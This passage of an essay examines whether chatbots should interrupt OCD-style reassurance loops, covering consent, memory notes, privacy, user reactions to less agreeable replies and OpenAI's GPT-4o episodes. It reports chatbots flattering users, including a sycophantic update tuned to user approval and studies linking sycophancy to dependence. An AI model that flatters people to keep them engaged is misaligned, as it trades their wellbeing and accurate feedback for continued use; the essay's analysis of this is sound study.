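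In another example, a dog passed close to a user who wasn't sure whether it had touched them. Gemini advised them to treat any skin exposed to saliva and contact medical authorities immediately. For someone with health anxiety, following this advice may become another round of reassurance seeking, this time with a doctor.

An exception for new symptoms also has a weakness, because an anxious person can nearly always find a new symptom, just as Tomas remembered the radio. A chatbot could limit the exception to a few specific danger signs, but it can't remove this problem without also turning away someone who is really ill.

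### Where the questions go instead

People who seek reassurance often ask someone else when a relative refuses, and Zaboski and colleagues advise therapists to plan for the same when a chatbot declines. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the declined questions people then ask elsewhere.

To keep a chatbot they liked, some ChatGPT users have gone to much more trouble than it takes to open a rival app. When OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, they built their own versions through the company's programming interface, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

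If Tomas wakes Ana instead, she loses sleep, but she can keep to their plan. A search engine or a second chatbot will just answer him. An interruption could therefore help one person and harm another, depending on where each turns next. In some cases, the urge may fade before the person finds someone else to ask.

Daniel might even benefit from talking to a friend instead. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. Those who got affirmation felt more strongly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, that they had already talked about the situation enough. They also expected to need slightly more effort to make someone close to them understand. A less affirming chatbot might leave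 more people wanting to talk to a friend, though the neutral chatbot never declined to continue.

### Checking that the block still works

Zaboski and colleagues call repeatedly testing a chatbot's settings a possible "meta-compulsion". This testing could follow the same loop as asking for reassurance. Suppose Tomas types "Could I have hit someone?" to see whether his instruction still works. If the chatbot declines, he is relieved and more likely to test it again. If it answers, he gets the reassurance he was trying to avoid and has a new reason to rewrite and test the instruction.

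Testing the instruction ten times may leave him less sure what happened in the last test, as repeated checking did with the stove in the checking experiments, though nobody has studied this with chatbot settings. Even software that worked every time might not solve the problem, because he could still doubt it. He and his therapist could test the instruction once together and agree that he won't test it between sessions, even though it may sometimes fail.

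A block can also remove help a person needs. Zaboski and colleagues point out that a patient who uses a chatbot compulsively for reassurance may also use it sensibly to translate, get started on tasks or draft emails. If treatment leaves someone unable to write an email, they argue, it has only replaced one impairment with another. Hailey would need a chatbot that helps with her wording but won't judge the tone of every new version, which is harder to build than one that refuses to look at emails.

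### Records of distress

A chatbot needs some record of last night's conversation to tell Tomas that he asked the same thing then. OpenAI already keeps such records for rare emergencies. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. These are kept for a limited time and so far cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not repeated worries.

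In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without these notes, so such notes needn't make ordinary conversations worse. The tests don't show whether people would agree to the notes if asked.

Notes about loops would cover far more people, and others could misread them. "Asked four times this week whether he hit a cyclist" looks like evidence of a crime to someone who knows nothing about OCD. A note about the new father's unwanted thoughts of harming his baby could look like a warning of violence. A system built to detect harm to others might make the same mistake and treat a frightened parent as a threat.

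Guo and colleagues strongly oppose giving details of people's mental health to AI companies, and want chatbots to respond sensibly without them. Many products already save whole conversations, but a short note adds risk because it records a conclusion about the person, which is easier to search for and misuse than months of chat. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the notes on the user's phone, deleting them after a week and letting the user read or erase them. It could also do without notes and look for repetition only within the current conversation, but the chatbot would then miss Tomas's return on Thursday.

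### Who decides that it is enough

A woman may want to talk about her divorce every night for a year, and no law or medical rule forbids it. A friend who tells her he has heard enough is limiting how much of his own time he gives. A chatbot has no need to do that, so when it stops her, its developer is judging what is good for her. The developer is also making that judgement for a great many people at once. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

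Some users already object to milder interventions. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts from a campaign on X to keep GPT-4o. Among the posts that gave a reason, 29% appealed to users' rights, such as the right to choose. A user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

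The campaigners were unusually committed. The posts Wu studied came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten each on average. We can't tell from their number how many users would mind an interruption, but the objection doesn't depend on how many people share it.

Consent in advance, such as Tomas's Sunday request, answers the objection for some people, because the chatbot then carries out their own decision. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a similar opt-in plan to let adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify when they might need support. But someone who has never heard of reassurance seeking won't switch on a setting to prevent it.

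For these people, a chatbot could point out the repetition once, explain why it is hesitating, and let them decide whether to continue. The drawback of leaving the decision to them is that some people in loops would continue every time, and the interruption would achieve nothing. A developer that leaves the chatbot as it is still influences its users, since a reply that ends by offering more analysis also affects how long they stay.

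### How people rate less agreeable replies

Companies have reason to worry that interruptions will be unpopular. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its quality 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. But the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified. The result shows that people prefer being told they were right to being told they were wrong. The study did not test a good interruption, which would do neither.

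Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Afterwards, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. In a separate three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation than those who used the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.5 against 5.7 out of 7), a difference that ratings taken straight after a chat would not show.

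More flattery doesn't always please people more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people discussed public policy with an assistant or got its feedback on emails. The assistant got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction when told to put accuracy first than when it behaved as usual, but making it more sycophantic than usual did not raise them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings of replies to personal and work conflicts rose as the replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then mostly fell when they became sycophantic. But in relationship conflicts, people found the most flattering replies warmer again.

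Chatbots seem to lose more approval by criticizing users than by not flattering them, so a chatbot that warmly declines to repeat an answer might be received fairly well. None of these studies tested this.

### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o that small groups of users had liked in tests. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company released the update because of users' positive reactions, even though some testers felt it was slightly off. Many vocal users then hated the flattery, so a version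 that does well in a short test can still be unpopular.

The opposite happened in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5. Some users complained that they had lost a friend, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to a company figure reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez. That figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, since it was no longer the default and only subscribers could select it.

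The protests don't show how people would react to interruptions specifically. Users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no earlier published study had tested whether such complaints were accurate. People also lost a familiar writing style and ways of working they had built around the model. Of the 1,482 posts analysed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model. Much of the anger was about losing it suddenly and without a choice. A company could avoid that problem by announcing interruptions in advance and letting people adjust them.

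### Use, revenue and motive

OpenAI was under pressure to grow, and some users disliked its safer model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, telling staff that this model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. So there is evidence that a more agreeable version made people more likely to return, and that the company tracked those returns and wanted more of them.

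No published study appears to have measured how interrupting loops would affect a company's revenue. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, but people had many reasons to subscribe when a new flagship model launched. A subscriber pays the same whether he asks about the stove once or 30 times, and the company pays for the computing behind each answer. The extra questions are therefore profitable only if they keep him subscribed or bring in money another way, such as through advertising.

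Even less is known about motives. USC's *Too Helpful to Help* (2026), a short essay on AI and OCD, argues that chatbots keep feeding compulsions because of their makers' "fundamental priorities", but gives no evidence of what those priorities are. Cheng and colleagues infer from users' preferences that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. That is plausible, but incentives don't show what a company intends. OpenAI's decisions are mixed evidence, since it released the flattering update but later launched a less validating model.

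OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. That is surely true of many of them. But a count of daily users includes both someone who returns for another recipe and someone who asks again about the same bump in the road.
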